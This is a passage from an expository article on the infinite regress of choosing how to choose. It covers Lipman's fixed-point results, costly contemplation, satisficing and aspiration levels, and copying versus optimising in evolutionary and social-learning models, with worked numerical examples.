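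The pool fails to be a fixed point if some procedure can use levels that climb all the way up to it. This depends on the cofinality of the limit ordinal, which is the length of the shortest sequence of smaller ordinals that climbs to it. The cofinality of ω is ω, because the sequence 0, 1, 2 and so on climbs to it and no finite list of whole numbers does. The cofinality of ω + ω is also ω, because the sequence ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on climbs to it, so going from ω to ω + ω doesn't help. But no sequence numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on can climb to certain larger limit ordinals. The smallest is ω₁, the first ordinal with uncountably many ordinals below it.

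A procedure's use of levels depends on its histories. A history is a record of the computations run so far and their outputs, and a procedure can choose a different computation after each one. In Lipman's first theorem, α is a limit ordinal, D_α is the pool of procedures from the levels below α, S^α is the pooled set of states, and D(S^α) is the set of all procedures on those states. Then

D_α = D(S^α) if and only if cf(α) > max(k, h(d)) for every procedure d in D(S^α),

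where cf(α) is the cofinality of α and h(d) is the number of histories that d can generate. In words, the pool is already complete exactly when the climb to α is too long for any computation or procedure to cover.

His second theorem limits the number of histories. If a computation has at most m possible outputs, there are at most mⁿ histories of length n. Every history is finite, even if the procedure never stops, so

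h(d) ≤ 1 + m + m² + m³ + …

The sum may be infinite, but it is the same for every level. Since there are limit ordinals with arbitrarily large cofinality, Lipman concludes as a corollary that the series always reaches a fixed point. For example, if outputs are finite strings of 0s and 1s and each computation draws on finitely many levels, a procedure has at most countably many histories, so the series reaches a fixed point by level ω₁.

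### One choice instead of many

The modeller works through these levels to find out what belongs on the list, so the agent does not have to. The agent then takes the option on the list that looks best. Lipman separates choosing from evaluating, since an agent can pick any option without computing, although it may have to compute to pick well. He rejects the demand in premise 4 for a separate choice at each level. He also rejects premise 2 for the choice from the full list, because the agent makes that choice on its first impression.

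Listing every procedure together also corrects the accounting in the example of the shifts, because each procedure appears with its full cost as the firm perceives it. If the firm perceives the costs correctly, it has no reason to go up a level.

Mongin counts Lipman's paper among the few systematic treatments of the regress. Lipman's model can include costs at every level, so it largely meets Mongin's demand on theorists who say that people optimise. It helps the agent less, because the agent's choice depends on perceptions that may be badly wrong.

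Lipman accepts that his proof does not show how to construct the list. It establishes that a suitable set of options, set of states and utility function exist, but not what they are for a given person. He also takes the agent's perceptions as given rather than deriving them from the facts. They may depend on how someone presents the problem. In his example, a player has 45,000 strategies, and the first is never better than the second. The player will probably notice this if the two are in adjacent rows, but may overlook it if the second is in row 20,000.

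The model therefore offers little help to someone who wants to know how to choose, because advising people to take the option that looks best to them would not change what anyone does. Suppose a person spends $14 worth of effort to win $10, having expected to spend only $4. In Lipman's sense this person chose optimally, because computing looked best at the time. So did someone who guessed blindly because computing did not occur to them. By this standard almost everybody chooses rationally, although the original argument concluded that nobody ever does. That may be acceptable in a model meant to predict behaviour, and Lipman used the approach elsewhere to explain why business contracts leave so much out.

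A complete list may also lack a best option. Suppose the agent thinks that the benefit of another minute of thought will always slightly outweigh the harm of the delay, but that thinking forever is worthless. Every procedure that stops then looks worse than one that stops a minute later, so no procedure looks best. The corollary guarantees that the list is complete, but the assumption that the agent takes the best option on it needs some further condition to rule out such cases.

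Some uncertainty also remains at the fixed point, because no procedure can resolve the uncertainty about itself. Before running a test, the agent can investigate how many resources the test will use, and before that, how many the investigation will use. But it has to begin with some step that it hasn't checked.

### Inferring the states from choices

A modeller still has to decide which impossible states to include. In *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, Lipman (1999) proposes inferring them from the agent's preferences. He gives three reasons for not simply adding every inconsistent state to Savage's theory, and suggests that these reasons may explain Savage's pessimism.

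One problem is that Savage's person must rank every act, and each added state multiplies the number of acts. If an agent can bet on any of the first 10,000 digits of the square root of 2, Lipman says the model needs at least 100,000 states. It would be odd to represent limited reasoning by giving the agent so many more acts to compare. Another problem is that some states would be strange, such as one in which 200 times 1 is not 200. A third is that Savage's theory requires the agent to have sensible preferences even after learning something impossible. Suppose it hears that envelope a holds $10 more than b, b holds $10 more than c, and c holds $10 more than a. There is no reason to expect sensible preferences in such a case.

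Lipman therefore starts with the consistent states and the ordinary acts. Suppose a box is empty if the 10,000th digit of the square root of 2 has a certain value, and otherwise contains $200. The digit does not have that value, so the box contains $200. An agent that takes $100 instead of the box must think the box might be empty, so the modeller adds a state in which it is. The added states help describe the agent's preferences, as its probabilities and utilities do. The agent never has to rank acts defined on these states.

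He says that the regress is then irrelevant. It makes no sense to ask how an agent could carry out a complicated task if the task is only the theorist's description of what the agent already does.

### Costly contemplation

Ergin and Sarver (2010), in *A Unique Costly Contemplation Representation*, apply this idea to people who have to work out what they want, the difficulty Savage had illustrated with theatre tickets. In their example, a coin toss will send a diner to a seafood restaurant that serves tuna and salmon, or to a steak restaurant that serves filet mignon and ribeye. The diner can choose a dish for each restaurant before the toss, or wait for the result and choose only one. If choosing takes effort, the diner may prefer to wait. Ergin and Sarver call this preference "aversion to contingent planning".

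Suppose (the figures are invented) that each restaurant has one dish worth 10 to the diner and another worth 4, and that finding out which is which takes 2 units of effort per menu. A guess is then worth 7 on average. A diner who waits for the toss thinks about one menu and nets 10 − 2 = 8. A diner who chooses before the toss nets 10 − 4 = 6 by thinking about both menus, an average of 8.5 − 2 = 6.5 by thinking about one and guessing at the other, or an average of 7 by guessing at both, which is the best option without waiting.

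Ergin and Sarver take as their data only the person's preferences between menus. They assume that these preferences form a consistent ranking, vary continuously, and show an aversion to contingent planning, and that adding an option never makes a menu worse. They also consider a diner whose choice from a menu may be replaced at random by a fixed dish. Changing the fixed dish must not change how the diner ranks the menus, because it does not affect how much thinking is worth. They prove that a person whose preferences meet these conditions behaves as though valuing a menu A at

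V(A) = max [ E( max EU(p | G) ) − c(G) ].

The outer maximum is over ways of thinking G, each with a cost c(G), and the inner one is over the options p on the menu. This is Good's test again, with thinking as the source of information. Ergin and Sarver also show how to compare two people's costs from their choices. With the figures above, the diner would give up a menu for any sure dish worth more than 8, or more than 9 if thinking cost 1 instead of 2.

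They offer this as an "as if" solution to the regress. They quote Lipman (1995), who says in *Information Processing and Bounded Rationality* that the objection amounts to asking "whether an agent is able to do whatever it is that he does". They add that higher levels don't change what an observer of these choices can see. "Find out what computing the digit costs, then compute it if the cost is $4 and guess if it is $14" takes two levels to describe as a series of choices, but it can also be described as a single way of thinking with its own average cost. In the same way, any problem with n levels has an equivalent with one.

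Rewriting the problem like this assumes that the person also handles the higher levels optimally. That might fail for longer menus, which the model assumes are never worse than shorter ones. Ergin and Sarver consider someone who prefers a short menu to avoid overanalysing the decision, and reply that a person who chooses the best way of thinking can ignore the extra dishes. But deciding which of 200 dishes to ignore also takes thought, and their formula does not fit someone who prefers a menu of ten for that reason.

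## Does settling for a good enough option stop the regress?

A diner choosing from 200 dishes can read down the menu and order the first one that sounds good enough. This is satisficing, which means taking the first option that meets a set standard, called the aspiration level, instead of looking for the best. A satisficer doesn't have to compare the dishes or finish the menu, and doesn't seem to need the best way of reading it either.

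If satisficing is rational, premise 1 of the regress argument is false, because a rational choice need not have the highest expected utility. That alone does not end the regress, because the chooser still needs some procedure to find a dish that is good enough.

### The house seller and the chess player

The American social scientist Herbert Simon proposed replacing the maximiser of economic theory with an agent that has only the information and computing power people really have, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). He saw no evidence that anyone performs the calculations of expected utility theory in a complex decision. He describes satisficing in the paper but does not use the word.

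Simon gives the example of a man selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Any offer above that is satisfactory and has a payoff of 1, and any offer below it is unsatisfactory and has a payoff of 0. This gives $16,000 and $25,000 the same payoff, though $25,000 is plainly better. Simon replies that the seller may never have to choose between them, because offers often come one at a time and he must accept or refuse each before he sees the next. The two values may also be a fair approximation if extra money matters less and less to him.

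Looking for a good option can take far less work than looking for the best. A chess player who wants a good move only has to recognise positions that are clearly won. Simon tried this on two positions from the middle of a game, where the next sixteen moves could be played in about 10^24 ways. He found that examining fewer than 100 lines of play was enough in each.

Settling for a good enough option also works when an agent has several aims and no way to weigh them against each other. Someone comparing jobs by salary, climate and prestige can set a minimum standard for each and take the first job that meets all three.

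### How the aspiration level moves

If the level for a good enough option is too high, no option reaches it, and if it is too low, almost any option will do. Simon suggests that the level rises when people find satisfactory options easily and falls when they don't. Lowering the level ensures that some option eventually counts as satisfactory, while raising it leaves fewer that do.

Some people widen their search instead of lowering their standard. Simon calls an agent more persistent the more it does this. He gave students and friends a problem that offered a chance of large profits or ruin, with odds they could not compute. They were very reluctant to choose from the options he allowed, and tried to invent safer ones. In principle there is a best degree of persistence, which depends on the value of the options and the effort needed to find them, but his central argument is that people generally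 do not know how much effort that takes.

The German economist Reinhard Selten, who first worked on the subject with Heinz Sauermann in the 1960s, gave a more exact account of the adjustment. His agent has several goals, each with a scale of steps, and its aspiration level is a list with one step for each goal. If it can't achieve the whole list, it lowers one goal by one step, choosing the goal it minds lowering least. If it can achieve the list, it tries to raise the most urgent goal by one step, and if that is impossible, the next most urgent. It stops when it can achieve the list but can't raise any goal.

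For example, someone looking for a flat wants three rooms and a 20-minute journey to work. There is no such flat, so she accepts 30 minutes and finds several. She then tries for four rooms, finds none within 30 minutes, and settles for three. She never has to decide how many minutes a room is worth in general. But she needs a starting point, a size for each step, and an idea of which goal is most urgent. A different starting point might have led her to a different flat.

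### What an exact threshold is worth

A simple search problem shows how satisficing compares with the best possible search. An agent sees offers one at a time, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and pays c to see each one. It takes the first offer that reaches a threshold t. A fraction 1 − t of offers do, so it sees 1/(1 − t) offers on average, and the one it takes lies on average halfway between t and 1. Its expected net payoff is therefore

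V(t) = (1 + t)/2 − c/(1 − t).

If the agent holds an offer of t, the next offer is better with probability 1 − t. A better offer improves on t by (1 − t)/2 on average, so the expected gain from one more look is (1 − t)²/2. The agent should stop when this gain is no more than c, so the best threshold is 1 − √(2c). If c is 0.02, the threshold is 0.8.

| Threshold | Average offer taken | Average spent on looking | Net payoff |
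|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (take the first offer) | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | −0.01 |

A satisficer whose aspiration level happens to be 0.8 behaves exactly like a perfect maximiser here, but they stop for different reasons. Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, describes satisficing and optimising as stopping rules that need different information. The satisficer stops because the offer in hand is good enough, and the optimiser stops because further search would cost more than it is likely to gain.

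An agent that uses a threshold of 0.6 or 0.9 instead of the exact one loses only 0.05, which is as much as two and a half looks subtract from its payoff. It would calculate those thresholds if it thought each look subtracted 0.08 or 0.005, so it can be wrong about that amount by a factor of four in either direction and still get 0.75. If working out the exact threshold takes more than 0.05 worth of thought, an agent that already uses 0.6 should keep using it.

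But discovering this took a calculation. An agent that has not done it doesn't know whether its threshold is in the range where errors do little harm or is one like 0.98, where they are disastrous. The calculation also assumes that the agent knows the range of the offers. If no offer is ever above 0.75, an agent with a fixed threshold of 0.8 will search forever.

Simon makes a similar point in an appendix about the house seller. The best price to hold out for on any day equals what the seller can expect if he refuses today's offers and sets the best prices from then on. He needs almost complete information about future offers to calculate this price, but he can use a price he already has without any of that information. A seller who lacks it will start with a high price and adjust it gradually as he watches the offers, until he accepts one, "without ever making probability calculations".

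A crude version of this does well in the search problem. An agent that starts with a threshold of 0.9 and lowers it by 0.1 after each refusal nets about 0.74, even though the rule ignores the cost of looking. If the offers lie between 0 and 0.5 instead, the same rule still ends the search and nets about 0.22, compared with 0.36 for the best threshold. But the starting point matters, because an agent that started at 9 would refuse its first 81 offers and spend 1.62 looking at them, more than any offer is worth.

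### Who sets the standard?

The regress now seems to return. At level 0 the satisficer chooses an offer, but at level 1 it has to choose an aspiration level, or a rule for adjusting one, and choosing well may take thought. At level 2 it has to choose a way of setting aspiration levels, and so on.

Simon wrote that an agent may have a whole hierarchy of rational mechanisms, and that the aspiration level may itself be adjusted rationally. He wanted theorists to make clear which level they were discussing, but he did not ask where the hierarchy ends. Mongin notes that Simon said nothing about the regress, and suggests this was because he mainly wanted to explain how people actually choose.

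In Schmidtz's example, a shopper buying toothpaste could try to stop at the precise point where looking at another brand is no longer worth the effort. She would then have to search for that point, and might need to know how likely she was to find a better brand, which is not worth finding out for toothpaste. If someone objects that a rough stopping point would do, Schmidtz replies that this is his point, because accepting one is satisficing about when to stop.

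This weakens the objection. The shopper needs a standard for what counts as a good enough brand, but can settle for a good enough standard too. People often seem to do so. Before looking for a house, the philosopher Jay Rosenberg listed the features he wanted and decided to take the first house with at least 85 per cent of them. According to Schmidtz, the first house he saw scored 85 per cent, so he bought it and stayed. A critic could ask why he chose 85 per cent rather than 80 or 90. If houses are like the offers in the table, the difference may have mattered little, though Rosenberg would have had to do some work to know that.

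### A rule that can approve of itself

A defender of satisficing can go further and say that the satisficer, unlike the maximiser, can answer the question at every level. Suppose the agent accepts any offer or method with an expected net payoff of at least 0.7. Its current method, using a threshold of 0.6, nets 0.75, so the method is good enough. If checking this took 0.01 worth of thought, the agent still expects 0.74, so deciding by checking was good enough too. The agent may stop at any level where the answer is yes, because its standard does not require it to look for anything better.

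A maximiser cannot approve of the threshold so easily, because even if 0.6 is good, 0.65 might be better, or a threshold that falls with time, or a method the agent has not thought of. Whether a method is the best depends on all its rivals, including other ways of searching for rivals, while whether it is good enough depends only on the method and the standard. In the bet on which programs halt, every betting program has a better one, so the maximiser can never approve of any. A satisficer content with 99.9 cents can submit a table of correct answers to the first ten questions, if it can find them.

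This is the best case for satisficing as an answer to the regress, but in one respect it exaggerates the difference from maximising. A maximiser that counts the cost of thinking can also stop if it knows that the most it could gain is less than the cost of looking. If it uses a threshold of 0.6, knows that no method nets more than 0.8, and would have to spend 0.06 to find a better one, it should keep its threshold. To know that it should stop, the maximiser needs an upper limit on how good the alternatives are, whereas the satisficer needs only a lower limit on how good its own method is. The lower limit is usually easier to get, because the satisficer can observe how its method has done so far.

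The satisficer cannot keep checking either. If each check lowers the value of the result by 0.01, five checks reduce it from 0.75 to 0.70, and a sixth takes it below the satisficer's standard. The satisficer therefore has to accept some "yes" without checking whether its method of reaching it was good enough. This breaks premise 4, which requires a rational choice of procedure at every level. The satisficer has a better excuse than the maximiser, since one more check would make a satisfactory result unsatisfactory, but it still has to explain why an unchecked answer can support a rational choice.

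An agent whose standard is too low may also approve of a poor method. With a standard of 0.4, for example, it will approve of taking the first offer, which nets only 0.48. With a standard of 0.81, it can't correctly approve of any method, because none nets more than 0.8, and it will keep looking forever unless its standard falls. So whether the satisficer's regress ends depends on its standard. Finding a method that meets the standard is no evidence that the standard is right, much as, in Lipman's model, an agent's taking the option that looks best to it is no evidence that the option is good.

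### Are all principles equally exposed?

Defenders of optimising have told Mongin that every principle of choice leads to a regress, so the regress is no objection to optimising in particular. He agrees that every principle leads to a regress, but he objects only to a regress whose recommendations never settle. The defenders therefore have to claim that the recommendations never settle for other principles either. Mongin answers that even if this were true, it would be a poor defence of optimising, because it would only show that optimising is as unjustified as its rivals.

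He also doubts that it is true. A routine could optimise up to some level and, at every higher level, keep the rule already in place one level below. Under such a routine, the firm that chose between one shift and two would match its shifts to the wage at level 1 and keep that rule at every higher level. The routine's recommendations settle immediately, whereas an optimiser recalculates at each level and may never settle. Mongin calls the comparison crude and admits that such routines may be "grossly inefficient".

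The comparison shows that some principles settle where optimising does not, but not that settling is a merit. A firm that always ran one shift, and kept that rule at every level, would settle just as quickly and would lose money whenever wages were low. The routine is also not quite satisficing, since it keeps the existing rule without any check that the rule is good enough. A satisficer would check, and might abandon a rule if the cost of the next level took the result below its standard.

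Accepting a good enough option doesn't make the higher levels free either. With the earlier figures, keeping the existing rule would still cost the firm 1 at every level. The routine helps only if the firm keeps its rule without running anything at the higher levels, but then it has stopped asking the question without finding an answer that settles.

Mongin credits Sidney Winter, not Simon, with first alluding to the problem in a discussion of bounded rationality. Winter wrote in 1975 of an "optimization which takes account of its own cost", which Mongin reads as a point about reflective coherence and not strictly about an endless series. Winter's phrase sets a very demanding standard, because an optimiser fails it by wasting even 0.01 on unnecessary calculation. A satisficer with a standard of 0.7 can waste the same 0.01, net 0.74, and still meet its standard.

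### Settling at the bottom or at the top

Satisficing can end the regress only if the agent is willing to settle at the top level, because the regress runs upwards. Suppose an agent calculates the optimal threshold of 0.8 exactly and then takes the first offer that reaches it. It satisfices over offers but maximises over thresholds, so it has only moved the search for the best up to level 1. An agent can also do the reverse, settling for a rough model of its situation but finding the best act within that model, as in Savage's advice to work within a small world.

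The computer scientist Ronald Loui, in *Defeasible Decisions* (c. 1989), recommends settling at the top. He treats each analysis of a decision as an argument that a fuller analysis may defeat. In his example, a traveller at an airport wants to rent an Alfa Romeo, and there is a 40 per cent chance that his department will pay. Counting only the expense and the pleasure of driving it, the Alfa is worth 10 if the department pays and −1 if it doesn't, an average of 3.4. A cheap car is worth 2, so he should take the Alfa. Then he remembers that his department chairman will disapprove, which lowers the two values to 8 and −4 and the average to 0.8, so he should take the cheap car. More thought about his colleagues or the weather might change the answer again.

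Loui calls the question of when one has thought enough to act "Hamlet's problem." He avoids the regress by accepting a less than optimal result at the highest level, and he doubts that "optimal" means much for an analysis that one could always extend. He allows an agent to reason about how to reason, but does not require it. Reasoning at one level may improve the choice of model at the level below, "but at some level, one has to take one's chances."

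Loui imagines telephoning the decision theorist Howard Raiffa from the airport for advice. Raiffa tells him to consider only the important factors, and Loui asks how important they have to be. Raiffa could suggest modelling the expected utility of leaving out various factors, which is a level 1 optimisation and would use up more of the call. Or he could suggest starting with whatever comes to mind and refining it later, which Loui thinks is the sensible answer.

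Loui's agent stops because time runs out, and it then does whatever looks best. Loui admits that if the agent had to find an argument for acting now, it would face Hamlet's problem again, since it could always look for a counter-argument. This works for a traveller at a rental desk with a queue behind him. It helps less for someone betting on a digit of pi, who loses something with each minute of thought but has no deadline. That person needs some reason to stop, or must be able to stop rationally without one. In Loui's account, computation done beforehand separates good strategies from bad, so the agent does not have to do this while deciding.

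### Is settling rational only as a means to the best?

Philosophers disagree about whether and why satisficing is rational. Michael Slote argued in his 1989 book *Beyond Optimizing* that it can be rational for its own sake. In his example, a house seller receives a good offer and could wait a few days for a better one at no cost or risk, but accepts at once because he is moderate in what he wants. Slote's later essay *Two Views of Satisficing* contrasts this with the instrumental view, on which seeking less than the best makes sense only as part of a larger effort to maximise, or where maximising is impossible. He concedes that his is the minority view.

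Schmidtz holds the instrumental view. Suppose the seller gets two satisfactory offers at once, one of $200,000 and one of $210,000. He can't justify taking the lower one by calling it satisfactory, because the higher one is too. Whatever makes the higher offer better is a reason to take it. Philip Pettit had made the same point in 1984. Schmidtz also suspects that Slote's seller seems sensible only because real sellers run a risk when they turn down a good offer, and our intuitions may not adjust when Slote stipulates that there is no risk.

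Slote replies that a rational person doesn't always need a reason for choosing one thing over another, as when someone grabs a blouse from the closet without knowing why she took that one. Schmidtz agrees that it may be rational for her to choose on impulse if she is late for a train. Being late is a reason not to compare the blouses, but it would not justify comparing them and then deliberately taking the worse one.

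Schmidtz distinguishes local optimising, which seeks the best result in one part of life, from global optimising, which seeks the best life as a whole. Someone who insisted on the best possible house might neglect their children and career. A global optimiser will therefore satisfice much of the time, but always for the sake of their life as a whole. He thinks one can ask whether satisficing or local optimising is worthwhile, but not whether global optimising is, because it already takes every competing goal into account.

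Byron (1998), in *Satisficing and optimality*, argues that a theory cannot consistently treat satisficing as a rival to optimising if it holds that reason only serves the ends a person already has. If a choice is meant to serve an end, it is hard to see how that end could be a reason to choose a means that serves it less well. A satisficer could respond by rejecting that view of reason. Couto, in *Satisficing and Maximizing*, a review of the 2004 collection that includes Slote's essay, lists Byron, Schmidtz, James Dreier and Jan Narveson as contributors who deny that satisficing is rational in itself.

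The instrumental view makes the regress harder to stop. On this view, a satisficer must justify settling by showing that it best serves some larger goal, which would take more calculation. Schmidtz says that there need not be a method for finding the global optimum, or even an optimum to find. In an example he borrows from John Pollock, an immortal owns a bottle of wine that improves every day. Whatever day he picks to drink it, the next would have been better. Schmidtz holds that picking some day is still the best thing to do, because the only alternative is never to drink the wine. The same reasoning would justify handing over some program in the halting bet, but it would justify a bad program just as well as an excellent one.

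However, a satisficer does not need Slote's view to stop the regress. Slote's seller knows that he could probably get a higher price at no cost to himself, while an agent that stops looking for better procedures usually doesn't know of any. Schmidtz proposes only a minimum condition on rational choice, which is that the agent did not recognise clearly better reasons for an option it gave up. An agent that uses a threshold of 0.6 and hasn't worked out that 0.8 is better meets this condition. If it learns that 0.8 is better and would lose nothing by switching, Schmidtz would require it to switch, while on Slote's view it could rationally stay at 0.6.

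## Does copying or emulating another reasoner stop it?

An agent that uses a threshold of 0.6 may never work out that 0.8 is better, but it could notice that a neighbour with a higher threshold does better, and copy the neighbour. The neighbour, or someone the neighbour copied, has done the calculating, so the agent seems to get a good procedure without having to calculate which one to choose.

Emulation here means reproducing another reasoner's choices or procedures instead of working out one's own, but the word has no settled use in this debate. Psychologists often use it for copying the result someone achieves without copying their movements. In computing, one machine emulates another by running its programs. Schipper (2005) opens *Imitators and Optimizers in Cournot Oligopoly* with a passage from Machiavelli, who advises a prudent man to imitate great men even if he cannot emulate, or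 match, their prowess. An agent might copy people who do well, act as an ideal reasoner would, or run many procedures at once instead of choosing one. These strategies need separate treatment because they run into different problems.

### Costly optimisers and cheap imitators

Conlisk's 1980 paper "Costly optimizers versus cheap imitators" models copying. His optimisers pay a fixed amount each period to find the best action in a changing environment. His imitators avoid this cost by copying what others did earlier. Whichever type has been doing better becomes more common. Conlisk found that both types can survive if optimising costs enough.

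A simplified version with invented figures shows why. The best action is a point on a line. Each period it moves up or down at random, by a distance whose square averages 3. An agent loses the square of its distance from the best action. Optimisers find the point exactly but lose 4 in doing so, while imitators copy everyone's average action from the previous period.

If everyone else optimises, a lone imitator is one period out of date and loses 3 on average. This is less than 4, so imitation spreads. But the average that imitators copy then includes other imitators, whose actions were already out of date. If a fraction p of the population optimises, an imitator makes up that fraction of its distance from the best action each period, and the best action then moves again. Its average loss L therefore satisfies L = 3 + (1 − p)²L, which gives

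L = 3 / (p(2 − p)).

An imitator's loss is 3.2 when three quarters of the population optimise, 4 when half do, and 6.9 when only a quarter do. The two types do equally well at one half, so the population settles there. If the cost of optimising were only 2, even a lone imitator would do worse than the optimisers, and imitation would die out.

In other models, the outcome also depends on the cost of optimising and on how fast the environment changes. *Behavioural Heterogeneity under Evolutionary Pressure* (Sethi and Franke, 1995) finds that selection favours sophisticated agents over rule-followers if optimising has a low cost. In *Imitators and Optimizers in a Changing Environment*, an optimiser outperforms an imitator if the shocks to the environment are large or the two interact only weakly. Larger shocks have the same effect in the example. If the square of the movement averaged 5, a lone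 imitator would lose 5 and do better to accept the cost of 4.

In Schipper's model, imitators earn more than optimisers even though optimising takes no effort. The firms all sell the same good. An optimiser chooses the output that would have been best against its rivals' previous outputs, an imitator copies the output of the previous round's most profitable firm, and every firm occasionally picks an output by mistake. Suppose there are two firms, production costs nothing, and the price is 12 minus total output. If both firms produce 4, each earns 16. If the imitator produces 6 by mistake, the optimiser does best by cutting its output to 3. The price is then 3, so the imitator earns 18 and the optimiser 9. Because the imitator is the more profitable firm, it keeps producing 6.

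The imitator does well here because the optimiser responds to it by producing less, not because it has copied a good calculation. Imitators' success is therefore poor evidence that imitation finds good procedures. But an imitator in Schipper's model needs to know only the firms' outputs and profits in the previous round, while an optimiser must also know how price depends on output and what production costs.

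### Does copying help everyone?

When half the population in the first example optimises, every agent loses 4 on average, the same as if nobody copied. The anthropologist Alan Rogers published a similar result in 1988. In his model, copying spreads because it takes less effort than learning for oneself, but the advantage shrinks as copiers multiply and have fewer learners to copy. Once copiers and learners do equally well, the population does no better on average than it did before anyone copied.

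So copying can spare an individual the work of calculating only if others still do it. If everyone imitated, nobody would find out how the best action had changed, and losses would grow without limit. Economists have found a related problem in games where players can watch one another experiment. *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* explains that each player may leave the experimenting to others, so the group does too little of it, although experiments with people have had mixed results.

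Rogers's result does not hold for every kind of copying. Jost and Li (2013) found that a population of individual learners and imitators can do better than one of individual learners alone. *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West* describes how theorists first saw copiers as scroungers of information that others had worked to get, and later found conditions under which copying benefits both individuals and populations.

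One such condition is that copiers can test what they copy with little effort. Suppose the right answer to a problem changes in one period out of four, calculating it takes 4 units of effort, and testing a copied answer takes 0.5. Everyone first copies an answer from the previous period, tests it, and calculates only if it fails. The average effort is 0.5 + ¼ × 4 = 1.5 units, compared with 4 if nobody copied. Everyone also ends up with the right answer, so there are good answers to copy in the next period. If the test took more than 3 units, they would do better to calculate from the start.

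### A tournament of learning strategies

Rendell, Boyd and colleagues held a computer tournament to find out how an agent should combine copying with learning for itself (*Why Copy Others?*, 2010). Each of the 104 entries was a strategy for individuals in a simulated population. An individual could learn up to 100 behaviours, whose payoffs differed and changed over time. On each turn, it could try to discover a new behaviour, observe what others were doing, or perform a behaviour it knew and collect the payoff. Discovering and observing each used up a turn, so copying took as long as trial and error.

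Individuals died at random, and individuals with higher average payoffs were more likely to leave offspring, which inherited their strategy. The entries first competed in pairs, and the ten most successful then competed together. Most theory at the time predicted that good strategies would mix copying with trial and error. The winner, discountmachine, by Dan Cownden and Tim Lillicrap, learned almost entirely by copying and gave older information less weight.

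Copying worked because individuals usually performed the best behaviour they knew, which filtered out the worse ones for anyone watching. Suppose payoffs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A behaviour discovered at random is worth 0.5 on average. Someone who knows three behaviours performs the best one, which is worth 0.75 on average, and a copier gets that behaviour in one turn. The copier doesn't need to know that the other person compared three behaviours, or how.

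The tournament also offers some support for Rogers. When Rendell and colleagues simulated populations that used only one strategy, the strategies that had done well in the tournament tended to produce lower average payoffs. Strategies that relied on copying did well partly at the expense of strategies that made more discoveries. Populations of copiers still gained some new behaviours through mistakes in copying.

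Strategies did not have to choose whom to copy, because the simulation picked the individuals to observe at random. They still had to decide when to learn and when to use what they knew. In a companion paper, *How copying affects the amount, evenness and persistence of cultural knowledge*, Rendell, Boyd and colleagues (2011) report that successful strategies concentrated their learning in periods when the environment changed. To do this, discountmachine estimated how soon its information would go out of date. Cownden and Lillicrap had devised this method before the tournament began, and its calculations did not reduce discountmachine's payoff. Deciding how to choose between learning and acting therefore had no effect on the payoff beyond the choice it produced, so the tournament leaves out the part of the problem that produces the regress.

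### Choosing whom to copy

Outside the tournament, a copier has to choose whom to copy. *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* counts at least 26 documented strategies, including "copy the majority" and "copy successful others". Different strategies may lead the agent to copy different people, so it faces a level 1 choice among them. It could copy someone else's strategy, but it would then have to choose whose strategy to copy. The same paper proposes that simple learning from rewards accounts for several of these strategies. If so, many people never choose a strategy, and learning rather than copying ends the regress for them.

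Following the majority can be very unreliable. Sobel (2000), in *Economists' Models of Learning*, describes people who decide in turn whether to make the same kind of investment. Each has a private test result, good or bad with equal probability, and sees earlier people's decisions but not their results. The value of investing is a weighted sum of all the results, counted as +1 or −1, with less weight on later ones. Suppose the weights are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, and the first person has a good result, so she invests. If the second has a bad result, it counts for only 0.9 against her 1, so he invests too. He would also have invested with a good result, so his decision doesn't reveal which he had. The same is true of everyone after him. If every result after the first is bad, everyone still invests, even though investing is worth about 1 − 9 = −8.

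Each person in this example makes the best use of the information available. A late arrival sees hundreds of people investing, but their agreement rests on a single test. Seeing other people's results as well as their choices can prevent this. Sobel reports a proof by Abhijit Banerjee and Drew Fudenberg that a population converges on the better of two options if everyone learns the choices and payoffs of at least two earlier people, given a condition on how informative the payoffs are.

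*Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* examines contests in which participants could copy code from earlier entries. Only 3.8 per cent of entries consisted of at least half new lines, and half were almost identical to the leading entry at the time, so entrants were copying methods and not just answers. They had little need to wonder whom to copy because the contest ranked the programs. However, the organisers had supplied the standard of success, and someone still had to write the improvements.

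People don't always copy when it would help. In a quiz experiment described in *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige*, participants who copied more scored higher when they could see how successful or how widely copied others were. Yet 68 of the 225 participants never copied, and only 19 copied on more than half of the questions.

A copier can thus avoid the regress if it already has a rule for whom to copy and does not ask whether a better rule exists, but it then depends on others having calculated well. If premise 4 is right that a choice is rational only if the agent has rationally chosen the procedure behind it, copying does not remove the difficulty. Someone must have rationally chosen the original method, and the copier must have rationally chosen to trust that person.

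### Doing what an ideal reasoner would do

An agent could also try to act as a perfect reasoner would, rather than copy real people. In the bet on a remote digit of pi, a perfect reasoner would name the correct digit. To do the same, the agent would need to know the digit, and it doesn't. The advice "play what a grandmaster would play" doesn't help a beginner at chess for the same reason, unless the beginner can ask a grandmaster.

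The best act for a perfect reasoner may also be a bad one for someone with limits. In a 1986 example by the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a book and is the best person to do it. Ideally, he would accept and write the review. But if he accepted, he would never get round to it, while if he declined, someone else would write an adequate review. Jackson and Pargetter conclude that he should decline. Critics reply that this excuses him too easily, because he could write the review if he chose to. That reply has less force when the obstacle is computation, because someone who can't work out a digit of pi in the time available couldn't do it just by choosing to.

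Becoming more like a perfect reasoner in one respect can make an agent's result worse. The agent may know some general facts about how a perfect reasoner behaves, such as that it considers every option and makes no errors in its estimates, without knowing what that reasoner would choose. In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved a general version of this problem, the theory of the second best. If one of the conditions for the best outcome cannot be met, meeting the others may no longer be desirable. Suppose a monopolist restricts output to keep its price high, and its factory pollutes a river. Breaking up the monopoly would make the goods cheaper, but the harm to the river from the extra output could outweigh that benefit.

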